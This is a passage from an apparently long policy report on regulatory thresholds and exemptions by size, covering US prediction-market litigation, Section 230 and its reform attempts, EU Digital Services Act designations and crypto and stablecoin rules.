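The CFTC resisted at first. In 2020 it opened a review of another exchange's contracts on National Football League games, and the exchange withdrew them in 2021 after the agency's staff drafted an order against them. In 2023 the CFTC barred Kalshi's contracts on which party would control Congress because it considered staking money on an election to be gaming. A federal court overturned that decision in 2024, holding that a contract involves gaming only if the underlying event does, and that an election is not a game.

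On that reasoning, a contract on a football match might well involve gaming. In January 2025 the CFTC opened a review of one exchange's sports contracts and asked the exchange to suspend them. The exchange refused, and the agency, whose leadership was changing, never barred the contracts. Kalshi also began offering sports contracts that January. Later that year the CFTC dropped its appeal in the election case, and in February 2026 the CFTC (2026) withdrew a 2024 proposal that would have banned election contracts outright.

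Many states regard the sports contracts as unlicensed betting. Whether they can enforce their gambling laws depends largely on whether the contracts are "swaps", derivatives over which the CFTC has exclusive authority when they trade on a registered exchange. The 2010 definition of a swap includes payments that depend on an event with a potential economic consequence, which, read literally, covers nearly every big match.

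On April 6, 2026, the Third Circuit ruled 2–1 for Kalshi against New Jersey. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), it was the first federal appeals court to hold that federal law overrides state gambling law for these contracts. Writing for the majority in *KalshiEX, LLC v. Mary Jo Flaherty*, Porter (2026) held that the contracts are swaps. Bloomberg Government's *Kalshi Stays Free of New Jersey Regs With Appeals Court Win* quotes his reasoning that New Jersey had framed the dispute too broadly, as one about all sports gambling, when the Act concerned trading on federally registered exchanges.

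The Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, ruled the opposite way on August 28 in a case from Nevada. CBS News' *Court hands U.S. states a win* reports that the judges found the contracts were in substance sports gambling, not swaps. In September the same court held that two California tribes would probably win their claim that Kalshi's sports contracts broke federal law on tribal gambling.

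The CFTC has tried to settle the matter by rule. In October, it took licensed sportsbooks out of the definition of a swap and proposed to write event contracts into it (Tupikova, *CFTC Carves Licensed Sportsbooks Out of the Swap Definition*, 2026). Without such a carve-out, a broad reading of "swap" would arguably mean that ordinary bookmakers were selling swaps illegally. In November, it approved separate reporting rules for some event contracts whose traders put up their maximum possible loss in advance (Crowdfund Insider, *CFTC Publishes Final Rule Concerning Data Reporting Requirements For Certain Event Contracts*, 2026).

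The CFTC approved the main rule on December 4 (Newsroom America, *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities*, 2026). The old text read as a flat ban on gaming contracts. According to Sieroty's *Kalshi attorney argues CFTC final rule makes Ninth Circuit ruling moot* (2026), the new text permits most sports contracts, including those on the results of professional and college games, but prohibits contracts on injuries, referees' decisions, single actions by particular players, fights, school sports and casino games of chance. It takes effect 60 days after official publication.

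Kalshi's lawyer has told the Ninth Circuit that the new rule makes the court's reading of the old one moot. That argument addresses only part of the decision, because the court also held that the sports contracts are not swaps, and an agency can't settle the meaning of a statute on its own. Kalshi plans to ask the Supreme Court to hear the case.

Meanwhile, consumer trading volume reached $30.8 billion in November 2026, nearly six times the figure a year earlier, according to Chad Beynon, an analyst at the financial firm Macquarie. By comparison, the CFTC's total for registered markets was a little over $25 billion for the whole of 2025. Kalshi had 65% of November's volume, and DraftKings, the daily fantasy company, had $872 million. Sports contracts accounted for $18.8 billion, slightly more than Americans staked with online sportsbooks, though the comparison is loose because a trader who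 buys a contract and later sells it can add to the volume twice.

### Whether the academic markets led to the boom

The caps kept the exempt markets small but somewhat hampered the research. They could not stop the same activity from growing on registered exchanges, and the staff eventually loosened them. There is only weak evidence that the huge prediction market industry grew out of the small exemption in the Iowa letter.

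Registered exchanges were already selling contracts on insurance losses, bankruptcies and the weather in the 1990s. The CFTC registered its first prediction market, HedgeStreet, in 2004, ten years before PredictIt opened. Kalshi won its election case on the wording of the 2010 provision, which does not concern no-action letters. Most of the growth in 2025 came from sports, which the letters to the two academic markets did not cover, and it followed the CFTC's defeat in court and a change in the agency's leadership.

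The academic markets probably mattered more as an argument for larger ones. By 2008 the CFTC was acknowledging that Iowa's data had arguably predicted some presidential elections better than professional pollsters, and people who wanted larger markets built on that record. Knowledge Problem's *Prediction Market Petitioners Urge Cftc to "First, Do No Harm"* sets out a petition for stake limits well above Iowa's "meager" $500, and for relief that did not depend on an operator's tax-exempt status. Iowa had set out to test whether prices can pool scattered information. The CFTC gave that idea official weight in its June 2026 proposal, which counted useful information in a contract's favour even if nobody hedges with it.

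It is unclear how much this argument sped up the industry. But if the CFTC had refused to exempt Iowa's market in 1992, researchers would have lost three decades of cheap data, and Kalshi could still have certified a contract on the Super Bowl.

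## Liability protection for young platforms, and what happened as they grew

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online services from most lawsuits over what their users post. Unlike the CFTC staff letters to Iowa and PredictIt, it has no numerical caps, so the same rule covers a hobbyist's message board and YouTube.

Under Section 230, an online service does not count as the publisher or speaker of material that someone else provides. If a user posts a false accusation, the victim can sue the user but not the site. A site loses this protection for anything it helps to create. A second rule in the section protects services that remove posts in good faith. Neither rule blocks federal prosecutions or claims over intellectual property.

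### The court cases before and after the law

In the early 1990s, American judges had to apply libel rules made for print to online services. A newspaper is liable for a libel it prints because its editors choose the contents, but a bookshop is liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that a book it stocked contained one. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal court treated the online service CompuServe like a bookshop. An outside firm supplied CompuServe with a gossip newsletter about journalism, and nobody at CompuServe read it before it went online, so the company was not liable for it.

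Prodigy, an online service with about two million subscribers, marketed itself to families. It screened posts for offensive language and had people enforce its rules on the message boards. When an anonymous user accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of fraud, the firm sued Prodigy. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York court ruled that Prodigy's moderation made it a publisher, like a newspaper.

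Together, the rulings favored services that did not moderate. Cox (2022), in *Section 230*, recalls that a service could avoid open-ended liability only by adopting what the New York court called the "anything goes" model. Christopher Cox, then a Republican congressman from California, wrote Section 230 with Ron Wyden, then a Democratic congressman from Oregon and now a senator. They wanted to let services moderate without facing that liability.

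Cox and Wyden also offered their text as an alternative to Senator James Exon's bill, which made it a crime to post "indecent" material where a minor could see it. The Senate adopted Exon's bill by 84 votes to 16 in June 1995, and the House passed the Cox-Wyden text by 420 to 4 that August. Congress enacted both. In 1997 the Supreme Court struck down the core of Exon's ban on free-speech grounds, but the Cox-Wyden immunity remained in force.

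The same year, a federal appeals court decided in *Zeran v. America Online* how far the immunity went. Someone had posted hoax advertisements on America Online for T-shirts that joked about the Oklahoma City bombing, and had listed Kenneth Zeran's phone number. At the worst point Zeran received an abusive call about every two minutes. He argued that Section 230 had removed only the liability a newspaper has for what it prints, so America Online was still liable, as a bookshop would be, for a libel it knew about. The court disagreed, reasoning that a service facing a possible lawsuit after every complaint would delete whatever anyone complained about, and would have a reason not to look for bad posts itself.

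Other courts followed *Zeran*. An American site can therefore know that a post is defamatory, leave it up and owe the victim nothing. In 2020 Justice Clarence Thomas argued that judges had read more protection into the law than its text provides.

### Protection that depends on removal

Congress dealt with copyright separately, in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. A site that hosts a pirated film owes no damages if it did not know about the film, takes it down promptly after a proper notice from the owner, and cuts off repeat offenders. It must also name an agent to receive notices, and it cannot profit directly from piracy that it has the power to control. If the user who posted the film objects, the site restores it after 10 to 14 working days unless the owner sues.

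The EU's E-Commerce Directive of 2000 applied a similar condition to every kind of illegal content. A host was not liable for material it did not know about, but it had to act quickly once it knew. The directive barred governments from making hosts monitor everything they stored, and required the European Commission to review the rules every two years. It did not set a procedure for sending notices.

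In the United States, a site can ignore a complaint from someone libeled in a user's post. In the EU, a site that ignores the complaint risks liability if the post is plainly illegal. Sites in both places have to act on complaints about pirated films.

Neither law had a size limit, and the copyright procedure worked very differently at high volume. It suited notices that one person wrote and another person read. Copyright owners now use software to send notices, and have asked Google to remove more than ten billion links from its search results. In *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield checked a sample from 108 million automated requests. About 4% of the requests pointed to material that did not match the owner's work, and more than a quarter raised other doubts about their validity. Many smaller sites still received few notices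 and handled them by hand, as Congress had imagined.

### Whether the drafters expected a small industry

Section 230's text gives little support to critics, who often describe the law as help for an infant industry that has since grown up. In the statute's findings (reproduced on govinfo), Congress declared that online services had already done well and benefited the whole country "with a minimum of government regulation". It aimed to preserve a "vibrant and competitive free market" that it said already existed.

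*Reply Comments of Co-Authors of Section 230* (Cox and Wyden, 2020) calls the infant-industry account an "urban legend". Cox and Wyden said they wrote the law because no site could check everything its users posted, and that this problem gets bigger as the internet grows. By their account, internet traffic was "measured in the tens of millions" when they wrote it. By 2020, billions of people were posting on some 200 million active websites. According to the Pew Research Center, about 14% of American adults were online in 1995, and about 95% are today.

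Cox and Wyden wrote this a quarter of a century later, while defending their own law against a Trump administration request that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) reinterpret it. But the 1995 record mostly supports their account. Cox argued from volume, telling the House that there was "just too much going on on the Internet" for federal censors to be effective. In the same speech, though, he said of the new technology, "We want to help it along", which does sound like help for a young industry. In a 2023 remark collected by NetChoice, a technology industry group, Wyden named "startups and small sites" as one of the two groups he wanted to protect.

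Cox reports that only 26% of House members had an email address at the time. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, told the Supreme Court in 2023 that Congress "could not have envisioned the Internet as we know it today". That is probably true of most of the other 418 members who voted for the text, but its authors probably did foresee how large the Internet would become.

Two other assumptions in the statute have held up less well. Congress found that users had "a great degree of control" over the information they received and expected that control to grow. It also assumed that the market was competitive. Today a handful of companies run the largest services, and their ranking software picks much of what people see. Cox and Wyden have a partial answer, which is that companies were already recommending content to users in 1996 (Wyden, 2023). That is true, but a list of suggested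 links is very different from a feed that software rebuilds for each person to keep them scrolling.

### Attempts to change Section 230

Businesses relied on the protection for two decades while Congress left it essentially unchanged. Wyden and Cox (2023), who wrote Section 230, count millions of websites, apps and other services that it covers. The United States also included a version of it in its 2020 trade agreement with Canada and Mexico, so a full repeal could conflict with that agreement.

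Congress has significantly narrowed Section 230 only once, in 2018. Victims of sex trafficking had sued the classified-advertising site Backpage over advertisements that traffickers had used to sell them, and in 2016 a federal appeals court held that Section 230 barred the suit. Cox thinks courts misread the law when they protected sites that seemed complicit in crime, but Congress decided to change the text. The Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act, usually called FOSTA, passed the House 388 to 25 and the Senate 97 to 2. It opened sites to certain civil claims and state prosecutions over sex trafficking, and made it a federal crime to run a site with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution.

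The evidence on the Act's effects is discouraging. Federal agents seized Backpage five days before the president signed it, using older criminal laws that Section 230 had never blocked. The US Government Accountability Office, in *Sex Trafficking: Online Platforms and Federal Prosecutions* (2021), found that prosecutors had used the new crime only once in almost three years, and that no victim had won damages under the new provision. It also reported that gathering evidence had become harder for investigators, partly because the trade had moved to sites hosted abroad. Some of that difficulty would have followed the loss of Backpage even without the Act.

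The amendment was aimed at a few guilty sites, but it also led many cautious sites to withdraw lawful services. The classifieds site Craigslist closed its personals section within days of the Senate vote, saying it could not take the risk. In a 2020 survey by Hacking//Hustling, a group of sex workers and their allies, most of about a hundred online respondents said the Act had made their income less stable. The respondents were volunteers, so the share is not reliable, but the reported effect is plausible.

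Broader proposals have failed, partly because the law's opponents want opposite things. According to Cox, Democrats complained that platforms removed too little false information, while the Trump administration complained that they removed too much speech. The administration's 2020 request to the FCC produced no rule. Two bills that would have treated companies differently by size also failed to become law. A 2019 bill from Senator Josh Hawley would have made immunity depend on proof of political neutrality, but only for companies with more than 30 million monthly users in the United States, 300 million worldwide or $500 million in yearly revenue. The PACT Act of 2020 proposed new duties on moderation, with lighter ones for small sites.

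The latest proposals would set an end date for Section 230 and leave its replacement for later. The U.S. Senate's *Sunset Section 230 Act* (2025), which has ten sponsors, five from each party, is led by Republican Lindsey Graham and Democrat Dick Durbin. It would repeal the law two years after enactment. A House bill from Harriet Hageman of Wyoming would end the protection sooner, at the end of December 2026, according to The Epoch Times. Both bills went to committee. The Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing on changing the law in March, but PolicyRisk's tracking page for the Senate bill still listed it as "Introduced" in late August. Neither bill had become law by early December, and both will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027.

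Narrower measures have had more success. The Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove nonconsensual intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request. In June 2026 the House passed a package on children's online safety, but the Senate had a competing bill (Roll Call, *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage*, 2026). Children's safety was also the original argument for Section 230. On the day of the House vote in 1995, Wyden told an interviewer that he had two small children, wanted to keep "smut and obscenity" away from them, and trusted private companies to do that better than the government (KLCC, 2026).

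Courts have recently done more than Congress to narrow Section 230. Many plaintiffs now challenge a product's design, such as features that keep children scrolling, rather than particular posts. In March 2026 juries in New Mexico and California found social media companies liable, and Durbin cited the verdicts when he renewed the call for repeal, according to MLex's *US Sen. Durbin calls to end Section 230* (2026). In August the Ninth Circuit ruled that Section 230 gives companies a defence against liability, not immunity from being sued. Techdirt's *section 230* page, which strongly criticises the ruling, argues that the law was valuable mainly because it ended weak cases as early as possible. A judge can still dismiss such a case early, but a company that is denied dismissal will generally have to wait until the case ends to appeal.

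### The EU's answer: keep the protection, add duties by size

The Digital Services Act, which the EU adopted in 2022, kept the E-Commerce Directive's protection for hosts and its ban on general monitoring. It added duties that depend on what a service does and how many people it reaches.

All intermediaries, including internet access providers, have a few basic duties, such as naming a point of contact. Hosts must also let people report illegal content and give reasons when they remove a post. Online platforms, which spread their users' content to the public, must also run a complaints system and label advertising. Platforms with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets are exempt from most of these platform duties. A platform that outgrows these limits keeps the exemption for another 12 months. Very large platforms never qualify, however few people they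 employ.

A platform or search engine enters the top tier at 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about 10% of the population. Entry depends on size and is not a finding of wrongdoing (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining VLOP*). Companies in this tier must assess and reduce the risks their services pose to society, undergo independent audits, offer a feed that does not rely on profiling the user, publish an archive of their advertisements and give researchers access to data (EU Law Analysis, 2025). They also pay a yearly fee towards the cost of supervision. The Act caps the fee at 0.05% of worldwide net income, so a service that makes no profit pays nothing. Virginia's $50,000 charge for fantasy sports companies did not vary with income.

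In the Act's preamble, lawmakers justified the top tier by arguing that very large platforms cause risks that differ in scope and impact from those of smaller ones. This resembles McKenna and Hartzog's point that greater scale can bring a difference in kind, not only in amount. The Commission must adjust the 45 million threshold if the EU's population rises or falls by 5% from its 2020 level, but by late 2025 the population had grown by only 2.7 million, or about 0.6%.

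### How designation has worked

Platforms publish their user numbers every six months, the European Commission designates those above the threshold, and the extra duties start four months later. The Commission named the first 19 services in April 2023. Its list of November 6, 2026 has 25 platforms and 3 search engines, from YouTube, with 416.6 million monthly users, down to the pornography site XNXX, with 45 million. The list includes Wikipedia, which is run by a charity and has 151.1 million.

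The European Commission's *On the application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025), a review required by the Digital Services Act, reports more designations than officials had forecast. A threshold based on user numbers was a good idea, because a law that named the big companies of 2022 would have missed the Chinese-founded shopping sites Temu and Shein. Neither ran a marketplace for outside sellers in the EU when lawmakers adopted the Act. Shein opened one in June 2023 and reported 108 million monthly users in February 2024, and the Commission designated it that April.

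Other designations took longer. WhatsApp's channels, which broadcast to followers, averaged 51.7 million users in the first half of 2025, and the Commission designated them in January 2026. Reuters reported that WhatsApp's private messaging stays outside the tier. OpenAI reported about 11 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function in the six months to October 2024, 41 million in the six months to March 2025 and 120 million in the six months to September 2025. The Commission designated ChatGPT only on August 31, 2026, when its figure was 159.1 million. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, the company has until January 2027 to comply.

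By the autumn of 2025, ChatGPT's search function had far more than 45 million users, but its legal category was still unsettled. The 45 million threshold applies only to an "online platform" or an "online search engine", and the Commission's 2025 review still discussed what would follow "if" AI systems fell within those definitions. The Commission eventually classified the function as a search engine. The threshold could apply to a product that lawmakers had not foreseen, but only after officials decided that the product fit a definition written before it existed.

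A platform can also lose its designation. The Commission removed Stripchat, a live pornography site, from the tier in May 2025 after its audience fell below 45 million, and the extra duties lapsed four months later. But the Commission kept investigating Stripchat's conduct during its designation, and issued preliminary findings against it in March 2026.

Most of the disputes have been about how to count users. The fashion retailer Zalando sells its own stock alongside that of outside sellers, and only the outside sellers' part is a platform under the Act. The Commission counted more than 83 million users, while Zalando estimated about 30 million from the value of outside sellers' sales. Only the Commission's figure is above the threshold. The General Court, the EU's lower court, sided with the Commission in September 2025. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General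 Court dismisses Zalando's appeal* (2025), when Zalando and an outside seller offered the same shoes, they shared one product page, and shoppers learned who the seller was only after choosing a size. Zalando could not show which users had seen outside sellers' listings, so the Commission was allowed to count everyone.

This makes the company responsible for poor data, which is sensible because nobody else can collect the data. Zalando's method also had an obvious flaw, since sales figures miss users who look at a seller's shoes but buy nothing. MLex's *Zalando to challenge EU court ruling upholding VLOP status under DSA* (2025) reported that Zalando planned to appeal and said the counting rules remained unclear.

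The EU's rules for counting a platform's users are still disputed. In September 2025, the General Court annulled the supervisory fees that the Commission had charged Facebook, Instagram and TikTok for 2023. The Commission had estimated their users with a common method based on outside data, and the court held that it should have adopted that method in a separate legal act. The court did not decide whether outside data is a fair way to count users (Tar and Newman, 2025, *Meta, TikTok win on DSA fees; EU judges leave methodology dispute unresolved*). In 2024, the messaging service Telegram said it had 41 million users in the EU, just under the 45 million at which the Digital Services Act's strictest rules apply, and the Financial Times reported that Commission officials were checking the figure.

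Amazon challenged the user threshold itself, arguing that a shop poses no systemic risk and that the duties violate its freedom to do business. It lost in November 2025. The court accepted that the duties are costly, but found that sorting platforms by number of users is not arbitrary, since a service with more than 45 million users may expose a large number of people to illegal content (Court of Justice of the European Union, *DSA*, 2025).

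The Commission, which runs the system, concluded in its 2025 review that the threshold is "well calibrated" to catch the intended services. Whether the duties make those services safer is harder to judge, and there is not yet much evidence. By November 2026 the Commission had fined three companies: X (€120 million), Temu (€200 million) and AliExpress (€550 million).

### The case for the protection, and the case against

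The argument that liability protection helps new entrants rests on the cost of lawsuits. Engine, an advocacy group for start-ups, estimated in 2019 that getting a case dismissed at the first stage cost between $15,000 and $80,000, and that a case that reached the exchange of evidence could cost $500,000 or more. Three early dismissals at $50,000 each would use up a year's revenue for a site that takes in $150,000. The cost of a lawsuit barely depends on the defendant's size, so it works like the fixed cost in Bradford's calculation. Engine's *30 years of Section 230 supporting user expression online* adds that, without Section 230, people with weak claims could force a small site to remove a post by threatening to sue.

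The free-speech argument is similar. A site gains little from any single post, so if hosting it carries legal risk, the easiest response is to delete it, even when it is true. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Mackey (2026) predicts in *On Its 30th Birthday, Section 230 Remains The Lynchpin For Users' Speech* that only the biggest services would survive repeal. He also opposes a general notice-and-takedown rule because people would abuse it to remove lawful speech. The copyright figures and Craigslist's retreat both support the worry that sites would remove too much.

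His prediction about survival is weaker. American platforms have operated in Europe since 2000 under a rule that makes them liable once they know about illegal content, and small forums exist there too. But the largest of those platforms first grew in the United States under Section 230, so their success in Europe does not show how a newcomer would have fared without it.

Critics of the immunity point to people like Zeran, who was harmed but had no one to sue because the author was anonymous and the company was immune. Companies that can prevent harm cheaply have less reason to do so if they are never liable for it. Critics also argue that the service has changed. A former House leader told The Washington Times (2026) that platforms had evolved from a "dumb pipe" into operations whose algorithms can increase the harm to users. Durbin said the protection's "usefulness has long since passed",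 WLS-AM reported.

Bradford's calculation suggests that the largest companies can best afford liability, while Cox and Wyden's argument implies that they need the protection most, because they host the most posts and could face the most lawsuits. These can both be true, since the cost of answering for every post rises with the number of posts, while the cost of a complaints system or an annual audit rises much more slowly. The EU's approach fits this well, because it kept the protection from liability the same for platforms of every size and made only the duties heavier for larger ones.

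American lawmakers would find some of those duties hard to copy. In *Section 230*, a study for Congress, Brannon and Holmes (2024) warn of First Amendment problems with proposals that restrict a service's editorial discretion. They add that if Section 230 were fully repealed, the First Amendment would probably still block some lawsuits, though fewer than Section 230 blocks now.

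## Crypto: leaving it alone while small, then rules by size

Crypto mostly grew without a written exemption like the ones for fantasy sports, PredictIt and online platforms. Bitcoin, the first cryptocurrency, appeared in 2009, and for most of the next decade governments wrote few rules for crypto-assets, digital tokens that people hold and transfer on a shared online ledger instead of through a bank. Laws against fraud still applied, but in many countries a crypto exchange needed no licence designed for its business. Officials gave the market's small size as one reason to wait.

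### Too small to threaten the financial system

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) watches for threats to the global financial system on behalf of the G20 countries. In March 2018 its chair, Mark Carney, also governor of the Bank of England, wrote to G20 finance ministers that crypto-assets did not endanger global financial stability at that time. Out-Law, a legal news service, quotes him as saying this was "in part because they are small relative to the financial system". Even at its peak, he wrote, the whole market had been worth less than 1% of global GDP.

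The Financial Stability Board (2018) repeated the judgement that October and called for "vigilant monitoring". The crypto market had shrunk from $830 billion on January 8 to just over $210 billion on October 4, according to LexBlog's *FSB sets out potential financial stability implications from crypto assets* (2018).

The Financial Stability Board's *Crypto-assets* (2018), a July report to the G20, set out a plan to monitor the crypto market's total value and growth, price swings, derivatives trading and, where data were available, banks' exposure. Most of the figures would come from public websites, and the FSB warned that traders could distort them, for instance by trading with themselves. The plan set no threshold that would require action, and the FSB cannot bind its members.

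By November 2021 the market had reached $2.6 trillion, about twelve times its value in October 2018. The Financial Stability Board's *Assessment of Risks to Financial Stability from Crypto-assets* (February 2022) concluded that crypto could come to threaten global stability. At its peak, the market had risen to nearly 3% of global GDP, the measure Carney had used. The report instead gave the peak as about 1% of global financial assets, which makes the market sound as small as it had in 2018.

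Waiting had also made the market harder to watch. The FSB could not say how close the danger was, because many trading and lending platforms were unregulated and did not have to report to anyone. Registered exchanges reportedly handled only 4% of trading in bitcoin derivatives. Some other platforms let customers take positions 125 times their stake, so a price move of 0.8% against them could wipe out the whole stake.

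The FSB's judgement also concerned only the stability of the financial system as a whole. The 2018 reports listed investor protection and money laundering as separate problems. The market was small enough that a banking crisis was unlikely, but its size was a poor reason to leave customers unprotected, because losing savings on an exchange hurts a customer just as much when the industry is small.

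### The narrower exemptions

The US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) acted early on money laundering, deciding in March 2013 who in the crypto business counted as a money transmitter, which has to register, keep records and report to the government. Under FinCEN (2013), anyone who obtained virtual currency to buy goods or services was a "user" and exempt, while a business that exchanged it for ordinary money, or that issued and redeemed it, was a money transmitter. People who mined bitcoins, creating them on their own computers, were exempt if they spent them but not if they sold them for dollars. A ruling in January 2014 extended the exemption to people who mined and sold on their own account. It had no size limit, so it also covered the companies that later filled warehouses with mining machines.

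This was a descriptive exemption, but hardly a small-scale one. FinCEN said it wanted to give certainty to people in "an expanding field of financial activity", although all the bitcoin in existence was then worth only about half a billion dollars. The guidance brought exchanges under the money-laundering rules, which burdened them but also gave them a way to operate lawfully. Those rules did little to protect customers' deposits.

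A June 2018 speech by William Hinman, a senior official at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), had more influence on the sale of tokens. Under *SEC v. Howey*, a 1946 Supreme Court decision, an arrangement is an investment contract, and so falls under securities law, when people put money into a common enterprise and expect to profit from the efforts of others. Hinman reasoned that once a network is "sufficiently decentralized", buyers no longer depend on any particular group's efforts, and securities law may stop applying. He thought that ether, the second-largest cryptocurrency and then worth about $50 billion in total, had reached that point.

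Hinman's speech gave his own views and was not binding, but much of the industry treated it as permission. It worked like a size threshold in reverse. A network usually has to grow before control of it spreads out, so a token could more easily escape securities law as it got bigger.

Some other rules did have hard caps. Since August 2017 a Swiss firm has been able to hold up to 1 million francs of the public's deposits without a banking licence. It may not lend the money out at a margin, as a bank does, and it must warn customers that no regulator supervises it. A firm that exceeds the cap has 10 days to tell the regulator and 30 to apply for a licence. In 2019 Switzerland added a lighter licence for deposits of up to 100 million francs.

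American state rules set much lower limits. The Uniform Law Commission's 2017 model law for the states exempts crypto businesses with up to $5,000 of activity a year in the state, and lets those with up to $35,000 register instead of getting a full license. California's licensing law exempts those with up to $50,000. Limits this low help someone testing an idea, but no exchange could have grown large while staying under them. The big firms grew as registered money transmitters, with unclear legal status, or offshore.

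### The failures

Mt. Gox, a Tokyo exchange that had once handled most of the world's bitcoin trading, stopped withdrawals in February 2014 and went bankrupt. It had lost about 850,000 bitcoins, then worth nearly $500 million, and later found 200,000 of them. Japan responded with a law that, from April 2017, required exchanges to register and keep customers' assets separate from their own, while most other countries still held off on regulating.

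The next big failure involved a stablecoin, a token meant to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. People use stablecoins to make payments and move money between exchanges. Most issuers hold dollars or short-term government debt in reserve. TerraUSD, which had about $18 billion outstanding in May 2022, relied instead on a promise that anyone could swap one coin for a dollar's worth of newly created Luna, a sister token. Each swap created an eightieth of a Luna token when Luna traded at $80, but 100 tokens when it traded at one cent. As holders rushed to leave, the new tokens drove down Luna's price, so each further swap created even more of them. The two tokens lost roughly $40 billion in value within days.

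FTX, one of the largest exchanges, collapsed in November 2022. It had secretly lent customers' deposits to a trading firm that its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, also owned, and about $8 billion was missing. A US court later sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

By the end of 2022 the crypto market had fallen below $1 trillion. Silvergate, an American bank that served crypto firms, lost most of its deposits after FTX failed, and the bank closed the following March, but crypto did not cause a general financial crisis. The people who waited were right on the question the FSB had asked in 2018, though customers and investors bore the losses.

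These failures sped up legislation, but in Europe it had already begun. The European Commission proposed its crypto regulation in September 2020, before TerraUSD or FTX collapsed. Facebook had announced its own currency, Libra, in June 2019, and officials could see how quickly a coin might spread among its more than two billion users. Libra never launched, but the prospect of such a widely used coin, rather than a large loss, led Europe to act.

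### How a stablecoin becomes "significant" in the EU

The EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation became law in 2023, and its stablecoin rules have applied since June 2024. It exempts small activities from some requirements. A company that offers an ordinary token for less than €1 million over 12 months does not have to publish the usual disclosure document. An issuer of a coin backed by a mixture of assets needs no authorisation while the average amount outstanding is no more than €5 million.

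At the top, the European Banking Authority can classify a stablecoin as significant if it meets at least three of seven criteria:

- more than 10 million holders;
- more than €5 billion in value outstanding or in reserves;
- more than 2.5 million transactions and €500 million a day on average;
- an issuer that the EU has designated as a "gatekeeper" under its digital competition law, as it has the largest technology platforms;
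- significant international use, including for payments and remittances;
- close connections with the financial system;
- an issuer that has another stablecoin and also provides crypto services.

The coin has to meet three criteria either in the first report on it after authorisation or in two reports in a row. National regulators report at least twice a year, so one busy month is not enough. The Authority then sends the issuer a draft decision. The issuer has 20 working days to reply, and the Authority must decide within 60 working days of sending the draft. Supervision moves within another 20 working days.

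For a coin backed by a mixture of assets, the Authority replaces the national regulator. For a coin pegged to a single currency, it takes over part of the supervision if the issuer is an e-money institution (a type of licensed payment firm). Banks that issue such coins stay with their usual supervisors. The issuer also needs a liquidity plan, regular stress tests, and capital equal to 3% of its reserves instead of 2%. A coin that shrinks can lose the classification.

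An issuer cannot easily avoid this test by staying just below one number, as a firm can with a single threshold. But the test is less predictable, because officials have to judge whether a coin is important internationally or closely connected to banks.

The regulation also has a hard cap, aimed mainly at coins pegged to the dollar. If people in one currency area use such a coin for more than a million payments a day, worth more than €200 million in total, on average over a quarter, the issuer must stop issuing it and present a plan to reduce its use. The cap is meant to protect the euro and other European currencies, so unlike the significance test, it treats wide use itself as the harm.

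### The GENIUS Act's $10 billion line

In July 2025 the United States passed its first federal law on stablecoins, the GENIUS Act (U.S. Congress, *119th Congress Public Law 27*). It lets an issuer with no more than $10 billion outstanding choose state regulation if the state's rules are "substantially similar" to the federal ones. A committee of federal officials has to approve each state's rules unanimously, and the state recertifies them every year. An issuer that chooses state regulation can still operate nationally (Congressional Research Service, *Stablecoin Legislation*, 2025).

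Once an issuer passes $10 billion in outstanding coins, it has 360 days to move to the federal framework, under which its state regulator and a federal regulator supervise it together. For an issuer that is not a bank, the federal regulator is the Comptroller of the Currency, who oversees national banks. Instead of moving, the issuer can stop issuing new coins as soon as the total reaches $10 billion, until redemptions bring it back under. An issuer that crossed the threshold on March 1, 2028 would have until February 24, 2029 to move, and could keep its state charter.

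The duty applies automatically, without a vote or finding, but a federal regulator can waive it. In deciding on an ordinary waiver, the regulator may consider only the issuer's capital and record, the state regulator's experience and the state's rules, so it can't refuse simply because the coin has become very large. A waiver is presumed if the state already had a suitable regime 90 days before the law passed, has won approval for it and has licensed at least one issuer. The regulator can then refuse only with "clear and convincing evidence" of a shortcoming or of a significant risk to the financial system. New York, which has licensed crypto firms since 2015, is the state most likely to benefit.

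Small issuers are already regulated, so the change of supervisor matters less than it would if they were exempt. Every permitted issuer must follow the money-laundering rules, and none may pay interest to holders just for keeping the coin. Issuers with more than $50 billion outstanding must also publish audited annual accounts, unless they already report as public companies. Some issuers may prefer to stay just under $10 billion, which the law openly permits by letting them stop issuing. Because that line is a fixed dollar amount, it is also subject to threshold drift.

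There is no experience yet by which to judge the GENIUS Act. The law takes effect on January 18, 2027 at the latest, according to *GENIUS Act Ushers in Comprehensive Federal Regulation of Payment Stablecoins*.

### What is still pending in the United States

Other tokens still have no comparable federal law. The Clarity Act, which the House passed in 2025, would divide oversight between the SEC and the much smaller CFTC, with the CFTC getting most of it. NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026) reports that Democrats opposed it as too lenient. The Senate motion to take it up failed 49 to 50 on September 15, according to EconoTimes' *Senate Vote Leaves CLARITY Act Pending as Lummis Cites Custody Rules* (2026), which still listed the bill as pending in late October. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January.

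The SEC has gone ahead with exemptions of its own. In August 2026 it proposed Regulation Crypto Assets, which WilmerHale's *A Step Towards Clarity* (2026) describes as its first proposal designed expressly for crypto offerings. A start-up could sell up to $5 million of tokens over four years without registering the sale, and a larger project could sell up to $75 million every 12 months. The rule would also override some state securities laws. Comments closed on October 20, and these exemptions remain a proposal. In September the SEC also created an "innovation exemption" for tokenized securities, which are conventional securities recorded on a blockchain. CoinLab's *SEC's Atkins signals formal rules for tokenized securities* (2026) reports that the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, now wants formal rules for these securities.

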